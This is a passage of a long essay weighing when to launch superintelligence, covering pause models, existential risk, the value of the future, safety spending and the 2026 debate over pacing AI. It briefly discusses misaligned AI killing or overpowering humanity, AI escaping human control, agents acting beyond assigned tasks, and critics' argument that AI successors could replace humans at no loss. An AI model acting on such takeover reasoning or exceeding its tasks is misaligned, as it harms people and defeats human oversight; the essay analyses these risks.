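If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, people alive now would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom tests this by assuming that mortality falls to one death per 1,400 people a year as soon as superintelligence becomes possible. In the scenario with five years of Phase 1 and an initial risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.1 years. The effect is larger in a scenario with an initial risk of 80%, where the best pause rises from 6.3 to 18 years, or to 34 if the discount rate is also halved to 1.5%.

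One critic in the discussion objected that the paper models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely a longevity breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that technical progress on longevity has been slow and that expensive treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence could speed up the research, and he considered this another reason to pause late rather than early.

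The critic is right that the estimate matters, but the record gives no reason to expect a breakthrough soon. World life expectancy at birth has risen by about four months a year since 1950. Much of that gain came from saving children, so adults have gained less.

Others suggested cryonics, which is preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. One of them remarked that Bostrom's reasoning makes a good case for it, because a small chance of a very long life is worth a lot and a failed attempt endangers nobody else. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and he sees formidable social obstacles.

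The prospect of a treatment can change the best date for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then choose to wait fifty years for safer superintelligence and face no more risk of death than they would in ten years at present rates.

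## Whether the future that could be lost would be good

Bostrom's calculations about launch dates leave out everyone who might live in the future. On the impersonal view, these people count too, and there could be so many of them that the present generation's welfare hardly affects the result. The result then depends mainly on how likely humanity is to reach that future and whether it would be worth reaching.

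### Why delay costs so little on the impersonal view

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity gives up by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about ten trillion stars. He assumed that technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ a second. About 10³⁸ people could then live there every century, so each second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he also gave a lower estimate of more than ten trillion lives a second, based on ten billion ordinary humans around each star.

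Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although these figures seem to favor the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could delay the settlement of space by decades at most. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.000005 percentage points would make up for a delay of 50 years.

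Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines the objection that people's influence on the distant future may be so hard to predict that near-term effects should decide most choices. This objection applies less to extinction than to most other outcomes, because extinction is permanent.

Bostrom also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that present lives are, and a civilization able to settle the stars could surely provide decent conditions. But it might not provide them. Rich countries don't give every hen room to turn around, though they could easily afford to.

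### When to stop waiting

Even on the impersonal view, humanity shouldn't wait for ever, because something else could destroy it in the meantime. A simple model shows when to stop. Humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction, δ, each year. If it launches superintelligence at time *t*, the launch kills everyone with probability *x*. Otherwise humanity is safe from then on and achieves everything it could. The only aim is to maximize the chance of that success, which is

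*P*(*t*) = e^(−δ*t*) · (1 − *x*(*t*))

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. If safety work removes a share *r* of the remaining transition risk each year, waiting one more year lowers that risk by about *r* · *x*. It also costs δ · (1 − *x*), the chance that background risk destroys a humanity whose launch would have succeeded. The two are equal when

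*x* = δ / (δ + *r*)

If safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk falls to just under 1%. At that point, another year of work would remove about 0.1 percentage points of risk, which is also the chance that something else destroys humanity during the year. If the AI risk starts at 50%, the wait is about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years in the undiscounted model for living people. The 38-year wait raises the overall chance of success from 50% to about 95%.

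| Yearly background risk | Risk at which to stop waiting | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.009% | 81 years |
| 0.02% | 0.19% | 53 years |
| 0.1% | 0.94% | 38 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years |

The top two rows use the superforecasters' and experts' figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and the third row is close to Ord's total. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war might use the bottom row, and would then launch at about nine times the risk that is best for humanity.

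The formula doesn't include the quality of present life, so the best launch date would be the same whether people were miserable or delighted during those 38 years. For someone who accepts the model, the present world is therefore "good enough" if it is safe enough to wait in.

One very odd result of the model is that if safety work achieves nothing, humanity should launch at once, even at a 99% risk of failure. This is because a constant background risk will eventually kill everyone. At 0.1% a year, that takes 1,000 years on average, and the model assigns those years no value. Giving them up for a 1% chance of success makes sense only if success is worth more than 100 times as much as those years. So present welfare is irrelevant only if the future after a successful launch is extremely valuable and a failed launch leaves nothing of value. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

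### How long the future would last

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that people who think existential risk is very high should expect a short future, and should therefore value reducing the risk less than they usually do. In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r*. The expected value of the future is

*v* · (1 − *r*) / *r*

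At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If someone halves the risk for this century only, the gain is the same whether the risk was high or low. If it was 20% per century, humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by ten percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, counting the present one, so the gain is half a century. If the risk was 2%, the chance rises by only one percentage point, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. With 8.2 billion people alive throughout, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth about ten months of one person's life.

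The result changes if later centuries are more valuable. If value grows with the square of time, the hundredth century is worth 10,000 times as much as the first. The case for reducing the risk is still weaker when the risk is higher. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth as much as nearly 50,000 centuries like the present one if the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 if it is 20%.

Pessimists can escape this conclusion if the danger is temporary. Under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level and stay there. Surviving the dangerous period would then lead to a long, safe future. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries as good as the present one, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

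| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Reducing risk has large value only if the danger passes quickly and almost completely, which Thorstad doubts. He finds that pessimists who hope humanity will grow wiser seldom explain how. If all countries acted as one, for example, they would consider the harm to everyone instead of only their own citizens. But a country with 5% of the world's people would then treat reducing risk as at most twenty times as important, which he considers far too small an increase.

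Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Countries also have an incentive to leave the cost of safety to others.

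Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the risk that pessimists fear. A colony on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably many centuries away.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. In the discussion below Harris's *Summary* of a later version of the paper, one reader objected that this possibility is the main reason most people believe the danger will end. Another replied that a godlike AI that fixes everything forever is an unproven idea, but later agreed that the possibility deserved more than a footnote. The objection is right, and it matters especially here because the rule for when to stop waiting assumes that a successful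 launch ends all danger. But Thorstad's doubts also apply to that assumption. An aligned superintelligence might detect every new pathogen and still help people invent weapons that nobody can foresee.

If a successful launch left the background risk at 0.1% a year, humanity would last only another 1,000 years on average. Cutting the launch risk by one percentage point would then justify about ten years of delay instead of 10 million. Since a launch wouldn't make humanity any safer, the only reason to launch would be to make life better, and the quality of present life would matter again. If life after the launch were twice as good as now, the best time to launch would be after 44 years, when the launch risk had fallen to about 0.5%.

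### Whether it would contain more good than bad

A long future is worth protecting only if it would be better than an empty one. At the end of his last major book, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered whether it would be. He leaned towards yes, because he thought our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calls Parfit's discussion brief and inconclusive.

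One way to judge whether the future would be good is to imagine the present world spread over many planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, built a model of this that includes people, farmed animals and wild animals. The total was positive when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight relative to people. For example, if an animal has a millionth as many neurons as a person, 10,000 of them matter a hundredth as much as one person by neuron count, but ten times as much by the square root. The choice between the two is largely guesswork, so the present world gives no clear answer.

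Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on an argument about what future people, or whatever beings succeed them, will want. They will probably want some things we consider good and many we consider neither good nor bad, but they are very unlikely to want exactly what we consider bad. If they have the power to get what they want, the future should therefore contain more good than bad on average.

People can cause terrible suffering without wanting it. Hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer, but they do because many people want cheap chicken. Animal-free meat could end this conflict, but future economies may have other uses for beings that can suffer.

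Anthis (2022) argues in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* that future civilizations could create enormous numbers of digital minds for work, scientific experiments or entertainment. Many of these minds might be able to suffer but unable to leave, protest or offer anything in exchange for better treatment. Someone could also create and torture them to put pressure on a rival who cared about them. Anthis grants that humans have made great progress in reducing violence, disease and oppression, but most of the beneficiaries were human, and the record for beings with no political power is much worse.

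Anthis scored the arguments on each side, then combined his own scores or other people's in several ways. About 30% of the totals were highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive, with almost none highly positive. These percentages are shares of the totals, not the probability that the future will be bad, and he urges readers not to take them too seriously.

Whether the future would be good also depends on how much weight suffering gets. A future with nine units of happiness for every unit of suffering is good overall only if a unit of suffering counts less than nine times as much as a unit of happiness. The philosopher William MacAskill, who is fairly optimistic about the future, mentions a tentative estimate of four to ten times as much, so even an optimist could regard such a future as barely worth having.

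Some people reply that humanity should survive first and decide later, when it knows more, whether to spread through space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this little weight, even though it supports their conclusion, because the worst futures are those where cruel or indifferent people are in charge, and those people would decide badly. Anthis adds that an advanced civilization spread over many star systems could not be shut down. Survival keeps more possibilities open than extinction, but that is useful only if decent people get to choose among them.

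Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply more convincingly that extinction might not leave the universe empty. Aliens, another species that evolved on Earth or an AI that had escaped human control might settle it and treat other beings worse than humans would. Efforts to prevent extinction also help to prevent smaller disasters. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, expects such disasters to make the distant future worse, and concludes that reducing the risk of extinction could be good even if the average future would be worse than extinction. This supports measures that promote peace and cooperation, but it doesn't show that survival itself is good.

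The argument from what people want supports modest optimism, and no opposing argument shows that the future will probably be bad. But Bostrom multiplies the value of an average future by an astronomical number. If that value is only slightly above zero, a small change in the weight given to animals or digital minds could make the total hugely negative instead of hugely positive.

### How far survival alone would get us

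MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with the philosopher Fin Moorhouse, that the future will probably fall far short of what is possible, even if it is well worth having. He estimates its expected value by multiplying the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century by the expected value of the future if it does, measured as a share of the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

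In his example, the chance of survival is 80% and the quality of a surviving future is 10% of the best possible, figures he says are close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of the best future. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

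The figure of 10% may seem far too low, since people could surely build a very good world if they were rich and free. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live as they like, at peace, with little suffering among animals or machines. They argue that even this world might miss most of what matters:

- It might be too small. If happy lives add value wherever they are, a civilization confined to one solar system achieves only a tiny fraction of what one that filled the galaxy could.
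- Its people might own digital minds that deserve rights, or give votes to so many of them that human values disappear.
- It might pursue the wrong kind of welfare. If only pleasant experience matters, lives full of striving and friendship could waste resources. If knowledge and friendship matter too, a universe of blissful machines would be nearly worthless.
- The first people to reach other star systems might claim them all and keep them for ever.

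People could make these mistakes without noticing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many earlier societies accepted slavery and the subjugation of women as normal. They consider the present a moral catastrophe too, partly because of factory farming, and say that the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. They don't claim that the present world is worse than extinction.

One suggestion is to treat the value of the future as a product of many factors, so that a serious failure in one greatly reduces the total. If ten factors each reach 80% of their best possible level, their average is 80% but their product is only 11%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the factors should be multiplied. A world with excellent science and no music seems to have lost only part of its value, but multiplying would put its value at zero.

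MacAskill measures the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. A future has 10% of the best possible value if it is as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. So if the common-sense utopia is worth 10%, an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction would be better than getting that utopia for certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that choosing such a gamble could still be wrong. But most people wouldn't even hope to get the gamble instead of the utopia, which is a reason to think that 10% is too low or that the scale leaves something out.

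In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against thinking a future is barren just because it achieves a tiny fraction of what was possible. Such a future might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed. This is a useful correction for anyone who would risk a good world because they can imagine a better one.

MacAskill's main doubt is whether anyone can do much to improve the distant future, so he claims only that this work is about as important as preventing catastrophe. The promising areas he lists include giving AI good values that it can reflect on, and preventing a small group from seizing power. He aims for what he calls viatopia, a state of society from which people could find their way to a very good future. He doesn't want to commit humanity to any particular ideal of that future.

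If the quality of the future doesn't depend on the launch date, low quality doesn't affect when to stop waiting, because it reduces the value of every launch date equally. Quality matters if it changes during the wait. Suppose moral and political progress raised it from 10% to 10.01% of the best possible future in a year. That relative gain of 0.1% would cancel a year of background risk, so there would be no reason to stop waiting while such progress continued. If quality instead declined at that rate, the expected loss from each year of waiting would double, and the best delay from an initial risk of 50% would fall from 38 years to 31.

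On the impersonal view, the state of the present world therefore matters mainly because of whether the institutions and values that will shape superintelligence are getting better or worse. Average happiness during the wait is still almost irrelevant. The recent decline in political freedom is bad news on this view, even though most people now rate their lives more highly than they did twenty years ago.

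### If AI systems carried on without people

The usual impersonal case for delay treats a takeover by misaligned AI like the impact of a giant asteroid, which would leave nothing of value. Some critics of delay reply that, unlike an asteroid, AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity could build a civilization of their own. If those systems were conscious and their lives went well, the future might contain as much value as it would have under human control.

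According to these critics, a utilitarian who wants as much welfare as possible shouldn't care whether it belongs to humans or machines. They agree that human extinction would be terrible for the people who died. But they argue that people alive today also have a lot to gain from AI that could cure diseases and slow ageing, so someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% has a personal reason to hurry. If the case for delay isn't about total welfare or the interests of living people, they say, it must rest on a preference for the human species as such. They compare the arrival of AI successors to each human generation dying and making room for the next.

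The comparison between AI replacing humans and children succeeding their parents is weak. Children don't usually kill their parents and they grow up with many of their parents' values, whereas a misaligned AI might kill everyone and share none of our values.

One opponent objected that nobody had given evidence for the very strong claim that an AI civilization would be as valuable as a human one. The reply was that nobody knows which would be better, so the reasonable response is to suspend judgement. Another opponent objected that AI systems will probably not care about the many things people care about, and that people have no guide to what is valuable except their own values. A defender of the argument asked whose values those were, since people disagree too.

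The critics also concede that a utilitarian could make a consistent case for delay by arguing that AI systems won't be conscious or will have worse values. They complain that supporters of delay seldom do so. That is a fair complaint, but uncertainty doesn't help the critics as much as they suppose. The model for when to stop waiting can show how much depends on the value of an AI civilization. Let *a* be that value as a share of the value of a human-led future. The risk at which to stop waiting becomes

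*x* = δ / [(1 − *a*) · (δ + *r*)]

The table again uses 10% safety progress, 0.1% background risk and an initial risk of 50%. It assumes that a background catastrophe would leave no successors.

| Value of an AI civilization compared with a human-led one | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as the human-led future is good | 0.5% | 44 years |
| Nothing | 0.9% | 38 years |
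| Half as good | 1.9% | 31 years |
| 90% as good | 9.4% | 16 years |
| Equally good | No limit | Launch at once |

A utilitarian who thinks an AI civilization is equally likely to be worthless or as good as a human one should value it at the average, which is half as much as a human one. This shortens the best delay before launching AI by only seven years. An immediate launch is justified only if the average is at least 98% of the value of a human civilization. Someone who simply doesn't know how good an AI civilization would be should arrive at an average that high only if they think it is about as likely to be much better than a human one as to be much worse.

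MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument affects this estimate in two ways. If the best futures are a narrow target, an AI with unintended goals will probably miss it, but so will people. The worse the human-led future is likely to be, the easier it is for an AI civilization to match it. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for those who expect humanity to waste most of its potential.

People who aren't utilitarians can also favour humanity without thinking that human happiness counts for more than a machine's. Mogensen mentions philosophers who hold that valuable things that already exist deserve protection even if something equally good could replace them. This view can apply to humanity as well as to an old forest or a language. The calculation above doesn't refute it, because the calculation rests on the assumption that one civilization is a fair exchange for another whenever the totals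 match.

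## What follows for the pace of AI and for safety spending

People who worry about superintelligence usually want to delay it and do more work on safety, both of which could lower transition risk. The worse the present world is, the more people lose with each year of waiting. That weakens the case for delay but not the case for safety work, because the people with the most to gain from superintelligence gain nothing if the launch goes wrong.

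### Why the sick need a safe launch too

Suppose a seriously ill woman has a 10% chance of dying within a year, and a healthy young man has a 0.1% chance. Launching the AI now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but if it succeeds, both of them will live very long lives. An immediate launch gives each of them a 90% chance of a long life. If developers wait a year, the woman has only a 90% chance of living to see the launch, so waiting wouldn't improve her chance of a long life even if it made the launch perfectly safe. The man is better off waiting if the delay lowers the risk by just a tenth of a percentage point.

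The man and the woman agree about safety work that takes no extra time. If more researchers and better tests could cut the risk from 10% to 9% by the same launch date, each of them would have a one percentage point higher chance of surviving. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, that adds 14 years of expected life. Those years are worth 28 of someone's present years if life after the launch is twice as good as their present life, and 140 if it is ten times as good.

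This doesn't mean the badly off should pay for safety work. An extra dollar matters far more to someone living on $3 a day than to the average American, so she could sensibly refuse to give up the same share of her income. This problem doesn't arise if AI companies or rich countries pay.

Money also can't always replace time, because no budget lets researchers test a system that doesn't exist yet.

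### What a year of delay has to achieve

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. Let *m* be the chance that a living person dies during the year of delay, *x* the transition risk if developers launch now, and *x*′ the risk if they launch a year later. A person who cares only about reaching the other side of a successful launch should prefer to wait if

(1 − *m*) · (1 − *x*′) > 1 − *x*

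The year therefore has to cut the risk by more than *m*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *m*). The table gives this break-even cut for the actual death rate and for Bostrom's constant hazard of 2.5%.

| Transition risk now | Cut needed if 0.75% die in the year | Cut needed if 2.5% die in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.74 points | 2.5 points (impossible) |
| 10% | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

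If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a year of delay lowers a 10% risk by one percentage point. That is enough to justify the delay under the first death rate but not under the second, which assumes a constant hazard. The first is the better guide to a one-year delay because a constant hazard overstates deaths in the near future.

If superintelligence prevented only two-thirds of these deaths, roughly the share that de Grey attributes to ageing, the break-even cut at a 10% risk would fall from 0.7 to 0.45 points. Adding a background risk of 0.1% a year to the full death rate would instead raise the break-even cut from 0.7 to about 0.8 points.

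The sum also leaves out the value of the year itself, which matters if a successful launch adds only twenty years to people's lives. Its largest omission is everyone who isn't alive yet. On the impersonal view, where only background risk counts against waiting, the break-even cut is about 0.09 points.

Finally, the sum treats a 1% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 1% of people. Many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse, so they should accept a delay that achieves less than the table requires.

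### Growth justifies little risk, but longer life might justify more

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones examined how much risk of human extinction people should accept for a richer world. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

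Jones estimates that a year of life is now worth about $250,000 to the average American, or six times a year's consumption. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra spending adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, while if γ is 2, welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

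If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and carry a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all for either value of γ.

In this model, poorer people should accept much more risk from AI. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone with half the average American's consumption should want to use the AI for more than 11 years, at a total risk of about 11%, while someone with twice the average should want to stop at once. These figures assume that growth reaches both equally, which a poor person has good reason to doubt.

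Jones's second model has a single launch with a one-off risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for different benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people are already fairly close to the most welfare that consumption can give them. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones describes them as being in the same units as the risk of extinction.

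Giving more weight to the future can therefore either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI makes people rich without lengthening their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because an enormous future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that the acceptable risk can exceed 90%. In a simpler example, everyone lives to 100, the same number of people are born each year, and AI would double lifespans. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

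For people on American incomes, low consumption is therefore a poor reason to hurry AI development, and illness and death are much better reasons. In Bostrom's results, too, longer life matters more than better life. Neither result shows that superintelligence would lengthen lives, but the high limits depend on it doing so.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting while safety improves. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include this option. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

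### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI anyway and calculates how much people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, paying that sum in yearly instalments would take 5 to 10% of income. This assumes that the spending would remove the whole risk.

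Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This shows that people will bear large costs to avoid risks of this size, though Jones doesn't claim that they gave up the right amount.

Safety spending might not work well, so the model accounts for its effectiveness. In the main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP on safety would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The model counts only people alive today.

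| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP achieves only a fifth of the possible reduction | 7.2% |
| A life after AI is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life after AI is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| Future people equal in number to those alive now also count | 29.5% |

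The two rows on the value of life show how the present affects the result. Safety spending protects the life people will have once the danger has passed, so it is worth more if that life will be better. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases should want to spend more on safety than someone who expects little from AI.

Spending nothing on safety can also be the best choice. Spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers is above 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years until the danger arrives, and the value of the lives that could be saved, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, so someone who thinks the danger is that small can consistently oppose safety spending.

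Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of safety spending and other uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't the probability that a given budget is right.

The weakest part of the model is the effectiveness of spending, which nobody has measured. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, and it is unclear whether there are enough capable researchers to use it well. The case for spending far more than now is stronger than the case for any particular figure. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he works, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

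Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention than now, so people can agree on a large safety budget even if they disagree about whether future people count. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, also argue for prevention. Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments can't base policy on the longtermist argument, because it also implies that people today should accept extreme sacrifices.

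### Is the present pace the right one?

There is no similar agreement about pace. Some people oppose both slowing AI down and speeding it up, perhaps because today's pace feels normal. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check whether such a view is based on reasons or on status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

In a Californian survey, two groups of electricity customers chose between different combinations of price and reliability, and most people in both groups preferred what they already had. One group had much more reliable power than the other. In that group, 60.2% wanted to keep their service, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the second group, 58.3% wanted to keep their unreliable service, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

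Bostrom and Ord developed their test for the question of whether it would be good to increase human intelligence. It works like this:

1. Someone believes that increasing a certain quantity would make things worse.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would also make things worse.
3. If they say yes, they must believe that its present value is better than the values just above and below it.
4. Very few of the possible values have this property, so they should explain why the present one does.
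5. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

Someone who rejects both a faster and a slower pace for AI has to explain why the present pace is best. Companies set that pace by competing for customers, investors and staff, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were also the best pace for humanity. Bostrom and Ord reject a similar argument, that evolution must have given humans the best level of intelligence. Their reason is that evolution favours whatever helps people reproduce, which may not make their lives go well.

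A better defence of the present course is that changing it would be difficult. Americans might reasonably keep their old units even if the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. Slowing AI would require laws, inspections and perhaps treaties, all of which could go wrong. Someone could also argue that a change in either direction might cause a disaster, but they would then have to compare the likely losses with the likely gains.

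Bostrom and Ord's second test allows for the drawbacks of change itself. Suppose that a shortage of computer chips is about to halve the pace of AI, and governments pay for better methods that keep it constant. Years later the shortage ends, and because the better methods remain, the pace is about to double. Someone who supported the subsidies and would now hold the pace down is at least consistent, but someone who supported them and would now let it double doesn't really think that the old pace was best.

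The tests don't show which direction is better, and they can't be used against people who already want a change. "The present pace" is also ambiguous. Developers increasingly use AI to build its successors, so progress may keep accelerating if they are left alone. Keeping progress at today's speed would then require slowing developers down.

### The argument over pace in 2026

The most prominent call for such a brake is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic. Amodei begins with the harm that AI could prevent. He believes it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then argues that companies must improve their models more slowly.

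Amodei had two main reasons for wanting to pace AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. AI systems were starting to speed up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what agents might do beyond their assigned tasks. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

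By the break-even calculation, a two-year delay would have to cut a 10% transition risk by about 1.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the delay would halve the risk, as "greatly reduce" suggests, it is easily worthwhile even for someone who counts only people alive today and finds the present death toll intolerable. The dispute is then about how much the delay would reduce the risk.

Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate their standards and pace, and that governments seek a global agreement. He doesn't want to halt training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. In 2023, neither Amodei nor Altman signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Amodei says the models of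 that time were too weak to act coherently in the world or carry out serious cyberattacks.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. These objections are about who gets superintelligence first, so better evidence about how well people live would not answer them.

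The companies' own pauses have been short. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on improving AI capabilities.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is almost lost for words at this offer. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop. If developers needed six more generations of models to reach superintelligence, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waiting periods would add up to at most twelve weeks. A twelve-week delay would be worthwhile if it cut a 10% risk by about 0.16 percentage points, so the delay itself is no reason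 to reject the offer. A better criticism is that the offer may achieve almost nothing.

In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. The appeal to benefits relies on the shortcomings of the present, but those alone don't rule out a pause that would make the benefits more likely, so his argument depends heavily on the other two reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that companies can build AI safely without arguing for it. Amodei also runs a company that would lose business if development stopped, which is a reason to want good evidence for this claim.

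In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably can't slow down for long enough on its own. If China refuses a deal, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without falling behind. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how hard the safety problem is, since a plan that provides one or two years for research helps little if the problem needs ten.

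### How a pause can go wrong

The calculations so far assume that a pause works as intended, but Bostrom lists many ways it might not. Developers could move to less careful countries or continue in secret. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. Regulators might also demand paperwork that slows useful products without making dangerous ones safer.

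Even a pause that stops development could increase the risk. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance suddenly once the pause ended, leaving people little time to learn from weaker systems. Governments might build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and later use it for other purposes. If the pause came too early and people thought it had achieved nothing, they might refuse another one when it would do more good.

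These dangers depend on the kind of pause. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead doing safety work, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. Governments can impose longer pauses, but these carry more danger of militarization and abuse of power. A well-enforced international ban, the kind of agreement Lifland wants, could prevent AI work from moving elsewhere. But it is also the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because no country would be left to restart the work if the ban lasted too long.

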